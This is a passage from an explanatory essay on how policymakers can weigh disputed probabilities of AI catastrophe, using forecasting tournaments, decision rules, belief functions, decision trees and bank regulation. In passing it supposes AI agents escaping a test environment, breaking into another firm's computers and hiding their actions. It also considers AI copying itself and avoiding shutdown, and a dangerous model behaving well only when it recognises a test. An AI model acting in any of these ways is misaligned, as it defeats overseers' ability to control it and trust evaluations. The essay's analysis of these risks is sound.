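FRI's second exercise shows how separate those parts are. One question was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The concerned group's median probability was 25% and the sceptics' was 1%, so the two groups disagree about the near future. Someone who initially gave each group's outlook a 50% probability should raise the concerned group's to 96% if evaluators reported these abilities by the deadline, and lower it to 43% if they did not.

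The policymaker's credence in catastrophe would also change, from about 12.5%, halfway between the two groups, to about 24% after the finding or about 10% without it. The concerned group's estimate would hardly change, since its median was 25% with the finding and 23% without it. Because the policymaker hasn't joined either side, she may learn more from the coming years than the people whose figures she quotes. But she would be assuming that whoever is right about near-term abilities is also right about catastrophe, and the tournament's near-zero correlations don't support that assumption.

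### Agreeing in advance on what would count

Both sides may be able to check their probabilities against precursors, which are events they agree would come before a catastrophe. For example, they might agree that no AI system will take over the world without first illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing power. They also have to agree beforehand on how much the event, or its absence, should change their credences. Suppose they accept that it has an 80% chance of happening by 2035 if AI is heading for catastrophe and a 20% chance otherwise. If it happens by then, the likelihood ratio is 4, so a credence of 25% rises to 57% and one of 0.1% rises to 0.4%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 1/4, and the same credences fall to 7.7% and 0.025%.

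The participants and organizers of FRI's second exercise proposed about 250 questions of this kind and made forecasts on the most promising ones. One of the best was the question about METR. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning its answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical member of the concerned group from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

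Part of the reason is that a sceptic's 0.1%, like Soares's credence in a cure for Alzheimer's disease, must equal the average of the credences she expects to hold later. So she can give at most a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or above, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Someone with a very low estimate must expect to change it only slightly, however open-minded she is.

The table shows each group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 for some of the questions. Participants stated the probabilities for the case in which the event happens, and the researchers calculated the others from the participants' answers.

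| Event by 2030 | Concerned group, if it happens | Concerned group, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off | 25% | 23% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Developers try to disable an AI system that cost at least $10 million because it sought power | 30% | 18% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 17% | 23% | 1.3% | 0.10% |
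| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 40% | 19% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers say they have halved their estimates | 6% | 32% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 28% | 17% | 1% | 0.02% |

The last two rows show whom each group trusts. The concerned group would change its mind most if AI safety researchers changed theirs, but the sceptics would ignore such a change. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds. Perhaps each group expects the people it trusts to change their minds only for good reasons. In that case, the useful precursor is whatever would convince those people, and the question doesn't identify it.

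The deadly events in the third row fail as an agreed precursor because they would move the two groups' estimates in opposite directions. The sceptics' estimate would be 13 times as high as without them, while the concerned group's would be lower, possibly because people would act after such a shock. But when FRI put a similar question to participants as a ten-minute exercise instead of a one-hour one, the concerned group's median rose to 37%. Since the direction of that group's change depends on the wording and the time allowed, such events would do little to settle the disagreement.

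The attempted shutdown in the second row comes closest to what the proposal requires. If it happened, both groups would give catastrophe about 1.7 times the probability they would give it otherwise, although their estimates would still be far apart.

The AI achievements of 2026 described earlier are less useful for checking these probabilities. FRI had also asked how the forecasts would change if AI solved new mathematical problems or reached a certain level of skill at forecasting. The new proofs and contest results count only if they meet the exact terms of those questions. The concerned group's median would be 20% if AI solved the problems and 24% if it didn't, and 26% if it reached the forecasting level and 21% if it didn't. The sceptics would stay at or below 0.2% in every case. Both groups already expected AI to become very capable, so further proof of ability doesn't address their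 main disagreement.

An incident in which AI systems broke their developers' rules would bear more directly on the risk of catastrophe, but people could still disagree about what it showed. A company might test a group of AI agents in a closed environment, only for them to get out, break into another firm's computers and keep working there until the company notices and shuts them down. A worried person would say that the agents had sought power, because they took access nobody had given them. A sceptic could say that they were only trying to get a good score on the test and had no interest in the computers for their own sake. FRI's researchers anticipated this problem. They warn that when people read a question about whether AI has sought power, those who expect AI to be dangerous will picture an alarming case, while those who don't will picture one that meets the wording only technically.

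The two could settle this only by writing down, before the incident, which facts would matter. They might agree that it counts if the agents kept the access after the test ended, copied themselves to machines outside the company's control, or hid their actions from the people in charge. They might also agree that it doesn't count if the agents stopped as soon as they had their score. Investigators could then check the records for those facts without having to determine the agents' goals.

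## Is there a workable alternative to a single probability?

The FRI sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, while the concerned group put it at 25%. An official who can't tell which estimate is better could keep the whole range instead of picking a number from it. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for acting on a range, which sometimes lead to different decisions.

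### Ellsberg's urns

The best-known argument for treating unknown probabilities differently from known ones comes from Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. Moscati (2024), in *Ellsberg 1961*, describes his two thought experiments. In the more famous one, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person draws one ball after choosing a bet from each of two pairs:

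| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair: red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| First pair: black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Second pair: red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Second pair: black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most of the people Ellsberg asked bet on red in the first pair and on black or yellow in the second. Both times they chose the bet with a known chance of winning, 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black or yellow.

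No probabilities fit both choices. Someone who prefers red to black must think red more probable than black. If she also prefers black or yellow to red or yellow, she must think black more probable than red, because both of those bets win on yellow. Her choices also break one of Savage's postulates, that a result two acts have in common should not affect the choice between them. Both bets in each pair pay the same on yellow, so raising that payment from $0 to $100 should not change which bet she prefers.

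Ellsberg tried the bets on leading theorists, looking for people who would keep their choices after they understood the conflict with Savage's theory. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu chose as the theory requires. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa did not, and felt guilty about it. Savage broke his own postulates and, when Ellsberg last tested him, stood by his choices. These reactions show that the preference for known odds is not just a careless mistake, but not that it is reasonable. Ellsberg considered the minority who preferred the unknown odds no less reasonable than the majority.

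In the other experiment, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people prefer to draw from the first, whichever colour wins. Raiffa pointed out that they could toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on in the second urn, which would give them a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix. This works for urns because the bettor can choose either colour, but an official can't choose whether a catastrophe or its absence will be the harmful outcome.

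In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) concluded that many people in such situations act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, without expecting the worst. Later theorists turned this caution into exact rules.

### One decision under several rules

Suppose a safeguard costs 2 and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that causes a loss of 100. Without it, the expected loss is 100 times the probability of catastrophe, so an official who minimizes expected loss should buy it if that probability is above 2%. She would buy it if she accepted the concerned group's estimate of 25%, but not if she accepted the sceptics' 0.1%.

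She could first combine the two estimates into one. The average is 12.6%, so she buys. Alternatively, she could take the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1 to 999 and 1 to 3:

√(1/999 × 1/3) = 0.0183,

or a probability of 1.8%. Her expected loss without the safeguard is now 1.8, slightly less than its price, so she doesn't buy.

Averaging makes sense if she thinks one of the two groups has the right probability but can't tell which. The result hardly depends on how low the lower estimate is. If the sceptics had said 0.001%, the average would still be 12.5%, but the geometric mean of the odds would give only 0.18%. A single estimate of 0% would reduce the geometric mean to 0%, whatever the other estimates were.

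The geometric mean of the odds is easier to update. As in the earlier example of a precursor, an incident with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the groups' estimates to 0.4% and 57%. With the geometric mean, the official gets 6.8% whether she pools the estimates before or after updating. With the average, she gets 28.8% if the groups update first and 36.5% if she averages first. To make the two averages agree, she would have to give the concerned group more weight after the incident, because that group had thought such an incident more likely.

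An imprecise probability avoids pooling by using a set or range of probabilities instead of a single number. Each probability in the set obeys the ordinary rules, and the official updates each one separately. After the same incident, her range would run from 0.4% to 57%, which is wider in percentage points than before, even though everyone agrees on how to interpret the incident. She also can't start from complete ignorance, because a range from 0% to 100% stays the same whatever she learns, short of proof. She has to choose narrower limits by judgment.

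The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule for such sets in 1989, called maxmin expected utility. For each act, a person finds the lowest expected utility that any probability in her set would give it, then picks the act for which this lowest value is highest. The rule accounts for the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn. It selects red over black because a bet on red is worth $33 on average, while a bet on black could be worth nothing if there are no black balls. It selects black or yellow over red or yellow because the first bet is worth $67 on average, while the second could be worth as little as $33.

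With the safeguard, the official's expected loss is 2 whatever the probability. Without it, the highest expected loss in her range is 25, so she buys the safeguard.

Savage proposed another rule, minimax regret, in 1951. Regret is the difference between the result of an act and the best result she could have had. If the probability is 0.1%, buying costs her 2, while her expected loss without buying is 0.1, so her regret from buying is 1.9. If the probability is 25%, her expected loss without buying is 25, while buying costs 2, so her regret from not buying is 23. The rule picks the act with the smaller maximum regret, so she buys.

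In this example, minimax regret always agrees with the simple average. If the range runs from *l* to *u* and the price is *c*, the largest regret is *c* − 100*l* for buying and 100*u* − *c* for not buying. Buying has the smaller of the two whenever *c* is below 100 times the midpoint of the range. Comparing decisions at a price of 2 doesn't show how much the rules differ, so the table gives the highest price she would pay under each.

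| Method | Highest price for the safeguard |
|---|---|
| The sceptics' estimate | 0.1 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.8 |
| Average of the estimates | 12.6 |
| Minimax regret | 12.6 |
| Maxmin expected utility | 25 |

Under maxmin, she pays exactly what the concerned group would pay and ignores the sceptics. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed instead a weighted average of the best and worst values. Under this rule, she would buy at a price of 2 unless she put more than 92% of the weight on the best value. Ellsberg proposed combining a best estimate with the worst value in the set. If her best estimate is 1.8%, giving just 1% of the weight to the worst case raises the expected loss to slightly more than 2, so she buys.

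A peculiar defect of minimax regret is that an option she rejects can change her choice between the others. Suppose the safeguard costs 15. Her largest regret is 14.9 if she buys it and 10 if she doesn't, so she doesn't buy it. Now add an alternative that costs 20, prevents the loss, and pays back 60 if the danger turns out to have been real. Its expected cost is about 20 if the probability is 0.1% but only 5 if it is 25%. Her largest regret is now 20 if she does nothing, 19.8 if she takes the alternative, and still 14.9 if she buys the safeguard, so she buys the safeguard.

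### When precaution has its own worst case

So far, buying the safeguard has carried no danger of its own. Suppose it would also delay an AI system that might have prevented a pandemic, and the pandemic would cause another loss of 100. If estimates of the chance that the delay causes this loss run from 0% to 30%, the official's worst expected loss with the safeguard is 2 + 30, or 32. Her worst expected loss without it is still 25, so under maxmin she shouldn't buy it. If the upper estimate for the delay were 20%, she should buy it. Her decision depends on the highest estimate in each range, which may be the one with the least evidence behind it.

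She also needs a list of the worst cases for every option. If nobody mentions the pandemic, she will buy the safeguard and think she has been cautious. To allow for everything, she could assume that either choice might cause an unknown catastrophe with any probability up to 100%. Her worst expected loss would then be 100 without the safeguard and 102 with it, so she would refuse every safeguard that costs anything. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* makes a similar objection to the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should guard against possible harms without waiting for proof. If regulators apply it to every risk, it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction".

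The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has nevertheless defended a limited use of worst-case reasoning. He discusses maximin, an older and stricter rule under which a person compares the worst outcomes themselves and ignores probabilities. In the original example, without the pandemic, she would compare a loss of 2 with a loss of 100 and pay any price up to 100 for the safeguard.

*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) starts from the philosopher John Rawls's view that maximin is attractive when people can't assign probabilities, care little about gains beyond the amount they can secure, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the idea with two options. One leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities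 would be foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, since otherwise people could invent a terrible outcome for any choice. As Sunstein notes, this is puzzling, because someone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already made a judgment about its probability.

Economists have objected that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein answers that this assumes the probabilities are known. He accepts a version of the objection when people know the probability falls within a narrow range. If the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, for example, it would be strange to pay almost anything to avoid it. Maxmin expected utility doesn't have this problem, because an official using that range would pay at most 0.05 to prevent a loss of 100.

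A more serious objection concerns Rawls's second condition, that people care little about what they give up. Sunstein thinks AI fails this condition because eliminating its worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. He also considers a society that faces many hazards at once. With 50 hazards like the one in the example, it would spend 100 on safeguards, as much as the loss from one catastrophe. If the sceptics' 0.1% were right for each hazard, this would prevent an expected loss of only 5. The society might then have no money left for a less severe hazard with a 90% chance of happening.

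Sunstein therefore recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Regulators can sometimes answer both questions without probabilities. Suppose one option could end in a gain of 10 or a loss of 5, and another in a gain of 15 or a loss of 6. Maximin would require them to take the first. Sunstein would take it if the difference between losing 5 and losing 6 were a matter of life and death, but not if it hardly mattered. When regulators know the range of possible costs and benefits, they may not need a special rule. A measure that costs $100 million and brings benefits between $150 million and $5 billion is worth taking at any point in that range.

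Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples. This is a limited endorsement of the maximin rule, which Sunstein (2019), in *Maximin*, had called "a terrible idea" for regulation in general. He found the rule attractive there under four conditions. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis might already justify eliminating the worst case, because it is likely enough or bad enough, so an official could reach the same decision with expected value. The safeguard in the example is such a case if she accepts any probability above 2%.

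### Belief and Plausibility

A range shows how far estimates differ but not how much evidence supports them. Lohn proposes that experts report the evidence for a catastrophe separately from the evidence against it. His method comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

He explains it with a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. In this theory, Belief is the strength of the evidence in favour of an outcome, so our Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the outcome from 1. Two sides are blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 between the two is the share of the die we haven't seen.

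If someone demands a probability, Lohn suggests 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. Another person might give each hidden side an even chance of having a star and get 5/12. Belief and Plausibility would be the same for both people, because neither measure depends on what they assume about the hidden sides.

Lohn writes an expert's view of AI risk as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief in catastrophe is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the corresponding probability is C/(C + N). A probability of 25% could come from C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0, which means the expert has no ignorance and finds catastrophe fairly implausible. It could also come from C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, which means she has almost no evidence either way.

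The sceptics and the concerned group could have the same Belief in catastrophe. If the sceptics assigned 0.0005 to the case for catastrophe, 0.4995 to the case against it and 0.5 to what is unknown, their probability would be 0.1%. If the concerned group assigned 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998, theirs would be 25%. The groups would disagree only about the case against catastrophe and how much is unknown. But nobody asked them for these numbers, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that they also differ in Belief.

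The theory also has rules for combining the judgments of independent experts. Lohn imagines one who is 15% confident of catastrophe and another who is 20% confident. If the rest is ignorance, the combined weight left on ignorance is 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68, so their combined Belief in catastrophe is 0.32. The Plausibility is 1 because neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe.

If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, the two partly contradict each other. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Under Dempster's rule, we discard the conflict and rescale the rest:

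Belief = 0.03 / (1 − 0.29) = 0.042.

Under a rule proposed by the engineer Ronald Yager, we treat the conflict as ignorance instead. Belief is then 0.03 and Plausibility 0.32.

The combined Belief can be about twice the experts' average or less than a quarter of it, depending on what they meant by the part they didn't mention. The same ambiguity affects whether the official buys the safeguard. If the sceptics, at 0.1%, and the concerned group, at 25%, mean that the rest is ignorance, their combined Belief is 25.1%, and she buys it. If they mean that the rest is evidence against catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives 0.03%, which is lower than even the sceptics' estimate, and she doesn't buy it.

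A result below both estimates makes sense only if each expert started from even odds and then found separate evidence against catastrophe. People who forecast AI risk have mostly read the same arguments, so their evidence is not separate. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. In this method, we raise each expert's numbers to a power that serves as that expert's weight, multiply them together, and rescale the results. With two equally weighted experts and no ignorance, this gives the geometric mean of their odds.

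Lohn admits that having several methods with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming. He cites the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, who showed how Dempster's rule can go wrong. In Zadeh's example, one doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%, while another is 99% certain of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. A tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible, so it has a Belief of 100% after Dempster's rule discards the conflict.

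Lohn also warns that people should be as sceptical of experts' Beliefs as of their probabilities, because both attempt to put a number on something unknowable. Experts may be worse at stating Beliefs because they have had more practice with probabilities, though it might be easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether her claim is true. Lohn's main aim is clearer communication. He wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it.

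These questions take little effort to ask and could reveal a misunderstanding. They don't settle what to do, because an official who learns that the Belief is 0.32 and the Plausibility is 1 still has to choose a rule for acting on the gap between them. Lohn suggests that high Plausibility may motivate stronger policies. But if people are equally ignorant about the effects of delay, a catastrophe caused by delay will also have high Plausibility.

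### The case for precise credences

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that people should have precise credences, because no rule for acting on imprecise ones is satisfactory. Suppose a woman puts the probability that AI will pass a certain test by 2030 at between 10% and 80%. Someone offers her a bet that costs her $10 if AI passes by then and pays her $15 if it doesn't. At 80%, she expects to lose $5, so under maxmin she declines. She then gets an offer of the opposite bet, which pays $15 if AI passes and costs $10 if it doesn't. At 10%, she expects to lose $7.50, so she declines again. If she had taken both bets, she would have gained $5 whatever happened.

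A person with a single credence who maximizes expected money would never decline both bets, because she would take the first at any credence below 60% and the second at any credence above 40%. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person could not have imprecise credences, because they allow someone to give up a sure gain.

Defenders of imprecise credences often prefer a more permissive rule called maximality, which forbids an act only if some alternative has a higher expected value under every probability in the range. A woman who follows this rule may take both bets. If she knows that both are coming, the rule forbids planning to decline both, because taking both is better under every probability. She can plan at the start to take both and keep to that plan. If she doesn't know about the second bet, she may still decline each in turn, so the defence works only for people who can foresee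 their choices.

Soares objects to maxmin in particular. In the series that includes *Knightian uncertainty*, he shows that the rule, though meant to be cautious, doesn't protect people from bad outcomes. Suppose someone must open drawer A or drawer B of a box, with no idea which of two boxes she has. In the worse box, drawer A has a 99% chance of losing her $1,000 and a 1% chance of winning her $99,300, so its expected value is $3. Drawer B contains $2 in that box and $10 in the other. Maxmin considers only the worse box, so she picks drawer A, because $3 is more than $2. If she does have that box, she will almost certainly lose $1,000.

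Under the maxmin rule, she guards against the worst case when she is uncertain which box she faces, but takes ordinary gambles on everything else. Soares thinks the distinction between these two kinds of uncertainty is arbitrary. He also describes a tennis match that is already over. A friend has given her a complicated logical sentence that is true only if Anabel won, but she hasn't worked out whether it is true. If she says her credence should be either 0% or 100% and applies maxmin, she will refuse to bet on either player, even at odds of a billion to one in her favour.

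Soares thinks caution belongs in the values people give to outcomes. If the official thinks the loss of 100 is twice as bad as spending 100 on safeguards, because society might never recover from it, she should count it as 200. She would then buy the safeguard at any probability above 1%, including the 1.8% from the geometric mean, without any special rule. Soares allows that maxmin can be a useful heuristic for people, because they are overconfident and gains matter less to them the more they already have.

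This addresses the concern of people who want to be careful about a severe loss, but not of someone who says that her evidence doesn't support any particular probability. For example, a pause in AI development could give safety researchers more time, or it could hand the lead to developers who care less about safety. After long study, she may be unable to say which effect is more likely, but also unwilling to call them equally likely.

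Her attitude differs from a credence of 50%. If she gave each effect exactly 50%, even a slight new reason for a pause should make her favour one, such as a rise from 34,000 to 40,000 in the number of people who have signed a letter supporting it. If her credence instead ranged from, say, 30% to 70%, she would raise both limits a little and still have no verdict. The official is in the same position with the safeguard. At a price of 2, maximality permits her either to buy it or to leave it, even if the seller then reduces the price to 1.9.

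Critics find the rule too permissive. In a discussion of philosopher Andreas Mogensen's paper "Maximal Cluelessness", one critic remarks that uncertainty about the distant future will not lead him to wander blindly into the road outside his hotel. A defender can reply that the rule forbids this if the critic cares about getting hurt, because wandering into the road is more dangerous under every probability he could reasonably hold. But when an official's range is as wide as 0.1% to 25%, the rule will leave many policies neither required nor forbidden. Defenders suggest that she then decide on other grounds, such as a duty to stop harms that are already happening.

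Another argument for precision is that good forecasters' exact probabilities beat chance even on difficult political questions, so rounding them to a wide range would lose information. This supports narrow ranges for questions like those the forecasters have answered. It doesn't show how narrow a range for AI catastrophe should be, because the forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on extinction. Defenders of ranges concede that the endpoints are arbitrary too, but reply that a range of 0.1% to 25% at least shows the disagreement, which a single figure such as 12.6% or 1.8% hides.

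### Testing policies against many models

Robust decision making starts from policies instead of probabilities. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed it for problems such as water supply and climate change, where people disagree about which model is right. Analysts list the policies and the uncertain assumptions, and calculate how each policy would do under many combinations of assumptions. They then look for conditions that a policy's failures share, change the policy to deal with them, and repeat the test. They want a policy that does acceptably in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

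Suppose the official has a third option besides buying the safeguard now and doing without it. She can spend 0.5 on preparations and buy the safeguard for 2 only if a clear warning appears. If a catastrophe is coming but gives no warning, she suffers the full loss of 100. She tests the options with the lowest and highest probability of catastrophe, a 90% and a 10% chance that a coming catastrophe gives a warning, and an expected loss of either 0 or 10 from the safeguard delaying AI. The table shows the expected losses, with two figures where the harm from delay changes the result.

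| Probability of catastrophe | Chance of a warning | No safeguard | Safeguard now | Prepare and wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.1 | 2 or 12 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.1 | 2 or 12 | 0.6 |
| 25% | 90% | 25 | 2 or 12 | 3.5 or 5.7 |
| 25% | 10% | 25 | 2 or 12 | 23 |

Suppose she can accept an expected loss of up to 10. Doing without the safeguard fails in the four futures with a high probability of catastrophe, and buying it now fails in the four where delay is harmful. Preparing and waiting fails in only two, where catastrophe is likely and usually comes without warning.

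She can't conclude that waiting has a 75% chance of success, because she chose the eight futures herself and has no reason to consider them equally likely. But she now knows that the plan depends on the chance of a warning. Even with a 25% probability of catastrophe and harmful delay, the plan stays within her limit if that chance is at least about 70%. She could pay for better monitoring to raise the chance, or buy the safeguard now if she thinks she can't get it to 70%.

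She can make this choice without deciding between 0.1% and 25%, but she has to judge whether dangerous AI systems would reveal themselves in time, and the sceptics and the concerned group may disagree about that too. The test also covers only the futures she thought to include. If she had left out the harm from delay, buying the safeguard now would have passed in every row.

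## Can simple decision rules manage AI risk?

When the official compared her policies, she still had to estimate expected losses. She could instead choose in advance a few facts that people can check, such as how much computing power went into a model or what it did in a test, and decide what to do in each case. Governments and AI companies already use such rules. People can apply them without stating a P(doom), but whoever writes them has to decide how many harmless models it is worth holding back to stop a dangerous one.

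### Fast-and-frugal trees

A fast-and-frugal tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions. At each question, one answer leads to a decision and the other to the next question, except at the last, where both answers lead to a decision. *Heuristics* (Neth and Gigerenzer, 2015) mentions trees for diagnosing depression, reducing civilian casualties at military checkpoints and deciding which patients need coronary care.

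*Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021) describes the coronary tree, a decision tree for choosing between intensive and normal care. The doctor first looks at one segment of the patient's electrocardiogram. If it is raised, she sends the patient to intensive care, whatever else she knows. If it isn't raised and chest pain isn't the main symptom, she chooses normal care. If it isn't raised but chest pain is the main symptom, she checks a short list of other symptoms and chooses intensive care if the patient has any of them. This tree can classify patients better than a logistic regression that uses all the information.

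A company could use a similar tree to decide whether to release an AI model. This one is only an illustration:

1. In tests, could the model break into well-defended computer systems? If yes, hold it back.
2. Did it go beyond the limits its testers had set? If yes, hold it back.
3. Did outside attackers get past its safeguards? If yes, hold it back. If no, release it.

Here the company releases a model only if the answer to all three questions is no. It could reverse either or both of the first two exits, for example by immediately releasing any model that can't break into the systems. Suppose each question gets a yes for 80% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones, and that the answers are independent. The table shows the results for all four arrangements.

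| Question 1 ends the decision on | Question 2 ends the decision on | Dangerous models released | Harmless models held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (hold back) | Yes (hold back) | 0.8% | 66% |
| Yes (hold back) | No (release) | 7% | 36% |
| No (release) | Yes (hold back) | 23% | 15% |
| No (release) | No (release) | 49% | 3% |

The two middle trees both have one exit of each kind and differ only in which comes first. Putting the "hold back" exit first cuts misses from 23% to 7% but more than doubles false alarms.

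The best tree depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. Among 10,000 models of which 100 are dangerous, the strictest tree stops 48 more dangerous models than the most lenient one and holds back about 6,240 more harmless ones. The strictest tree is better only if releasing a dangerous model is at least 130 times as bad as holding back a harmless one. If 1,000 of the models are dangerous, it is better if releasing a dangerous model is at least 12 times as bad.

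An engineer can apply the tree without these figures, but whoever chose the exits relied on some view of them, even an unwritten one. That view can be very rough. For example, if everyone agrees that a miss is at least 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, they should prefer the strictest tree to the most lenient one as long as more than about one model in 7,600 is dangerous.

The low miss rate of the strictest tree also depends on the answers being independent. A dangerous model that recognized when it was being tested, and behaved well each time, would get a no on all three questions. If the three answers always agreed, the extra questions would add no information, and all four trees would release 20% of the dangerous models and hold back 30% of the harmless ones.

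### What happened when researchers tried this on banks

Banking provides the best-developed test of simple rules for preventing disasters. A bank fails when its losses exceed its capital, which is the owners' money. The simplest measure of safety is the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets. Regulators have mostly relied on a risk-weighted ratio, which multiplies each asset by a weight for its riskiness before dividing.

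Under the first international rules, agreed in 1988, mortgages had a weight of 50% and corporate loans 100%. Two banks that each have $100 billion in assets and $4 billion in capital both have a leverage ratio of 4%. If one holds only mortgages and the other only corporate loans, their risk-weighted ratios are 8% and 4%. Later rules let banks estimate the risks with their own models, which for a large bank could involve several million parameters.

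In *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) compared the leverage ratios and risk-weighted ratios of about 100 banks with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. During the financial crisis that followed, 37 of them failed, meaning they went into resolution or needed government intervention. The failed banks' leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', a statistically significant difference, but their risk-weighted ratios had not been significantly different.

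Aikman, Gigerenzer and colleagues used a similar sample of 116 banks in 25 countries, and 42 of the banks failed. The best cutoff for the leverage ratio was 4.15%. A regulator who flagged every bank below it would have caught 74% of the failures and wrongly flagged 35% of the survivors.

They also built a decision tree with four questions. It flags a bank whose leverage ratio is below 4.1%, or whose shares are worth less than 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets. It clears any remaining bank that has borrowed little from other institutions and investors, and flags the rest if their loans are more than 1.4 times their deposits. The Swiss bank UBS had a leverage ratio of 1.7%, so the tree flags it at the first question, although its other figures looked healthy. The American bank Wachovia passes because none of the questions covers the risky mortgages that helped bring it down.

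The tree caught 82% of the failures but wrongly flagged 50% of the survivors. Compared with the leverage ratio alone, it caught about 3 more failing banks and wrongly flagged about 11 more sound ones. A regulator should therefore prefer the tree only if missing a failure is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. Haldane and Madouros found a similar trade-off when they looked for the right minimum leverage ratio. A minimum of about 4% would have kept the two kinds of error lowest overall, but guarding the largest banks against failure would have required more than 7%. The international rules set the minimum at 3%.

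These hit rates overstate how well the rules predict, because Aikman and colleagues calculated them on the same banks they had used to choose the cutoffs. In a fairer test, they fitted a tree to 70% of the banks and predicted outcomes for the other 30%, repeating this 1,000 times with a new random split each time. The tree did about as well as a logistic regression with the same indicators, and which one predicted better depended on whether the indicators included the amount a bank had borrowed from other institutions. This supports using a tree because it is easier to understand and explain, but not because it predicts better.

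The result for the leverage ratio also reversed in a group of 8,500 mostly small US banks, of which 442 failed. Haldane and Madouros found that the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure in this group and the leverage ratio did not. They suggest that small banks may have risks that are easier to measure, or that the leverage ratio may have stopped working because US banks already had to meet a minimum and could take on riskier assets without breaching it. Even in this group, when they fitted a model with five indicators to only 100 banks, it did worse than giving every bank the same chance of failure.

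*Setting the record straight on why leverage ratio must change*, a banking industry opinion piece in American Banker, reports that US banks with higher leverage ratios were more likely to fail. The analysis considered leverage ratios and risk-weighted ratios together, and among banks with the same risk-weighted ratio, a higher leverage ratio is a sign of riskier assets. For example, if two banks both have a risk-weighted ratio of 8%, but one holds only mortgages and the other only corporate loans, their leverage ratios are 4% and 8%. The result therefore doesn't show that capital itself is dangerous.

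A simple rule can still serve its purpose even though people change their behaviour in response to it. In *The Leverage Ratio, Risk Taking and Bank Stability*, Grill, Lang and Smith found that European banks bound by a minimum leverage ratio took slightly more risk, but that the extra capital more than offset the added risk.

Another experiment by Aikman and colleagues shows that estimates from calm periods can understate risk. They simulated long histories of loan defaults from records going back to 1920. A bank that estimated its risks from the previous five years ran short of capital ten times as often as the rules intended, because its estimates fell after a few quiet years. Fixed weights never left a typical portfolio short, although they required more capital. The bank's own model did better on the riskiest loans, and setting a minimum for its estimates improved it considerably.

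Nobody can repeat this work for AI catastrophe. Aikman and colleagues could choose a cutoff of 4.15% because 42 banks had failed and they could see those banks' figures. The 80% and 30% in the tree for releasing a model are invented, and researchers have no list of models that caused a catastrophe to use in correcting them. They could test such a tree on smaller harms, such as models that criminals later used in serious attacks. But if a rule that worked for the largest banks failed for small ones in the same crisis, a rule that predicts ordinary misuse may well fail to predict catastrophe.

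### A limit on training compute

One rule in the European Union's AI Act depends only on the amount of computation used to train a model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

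Developers can estimate the number before training starts. For most language models it is roughly

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

where tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. With 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold. Two people who disagree completely about whether AI will seek power can still agree on this figure.

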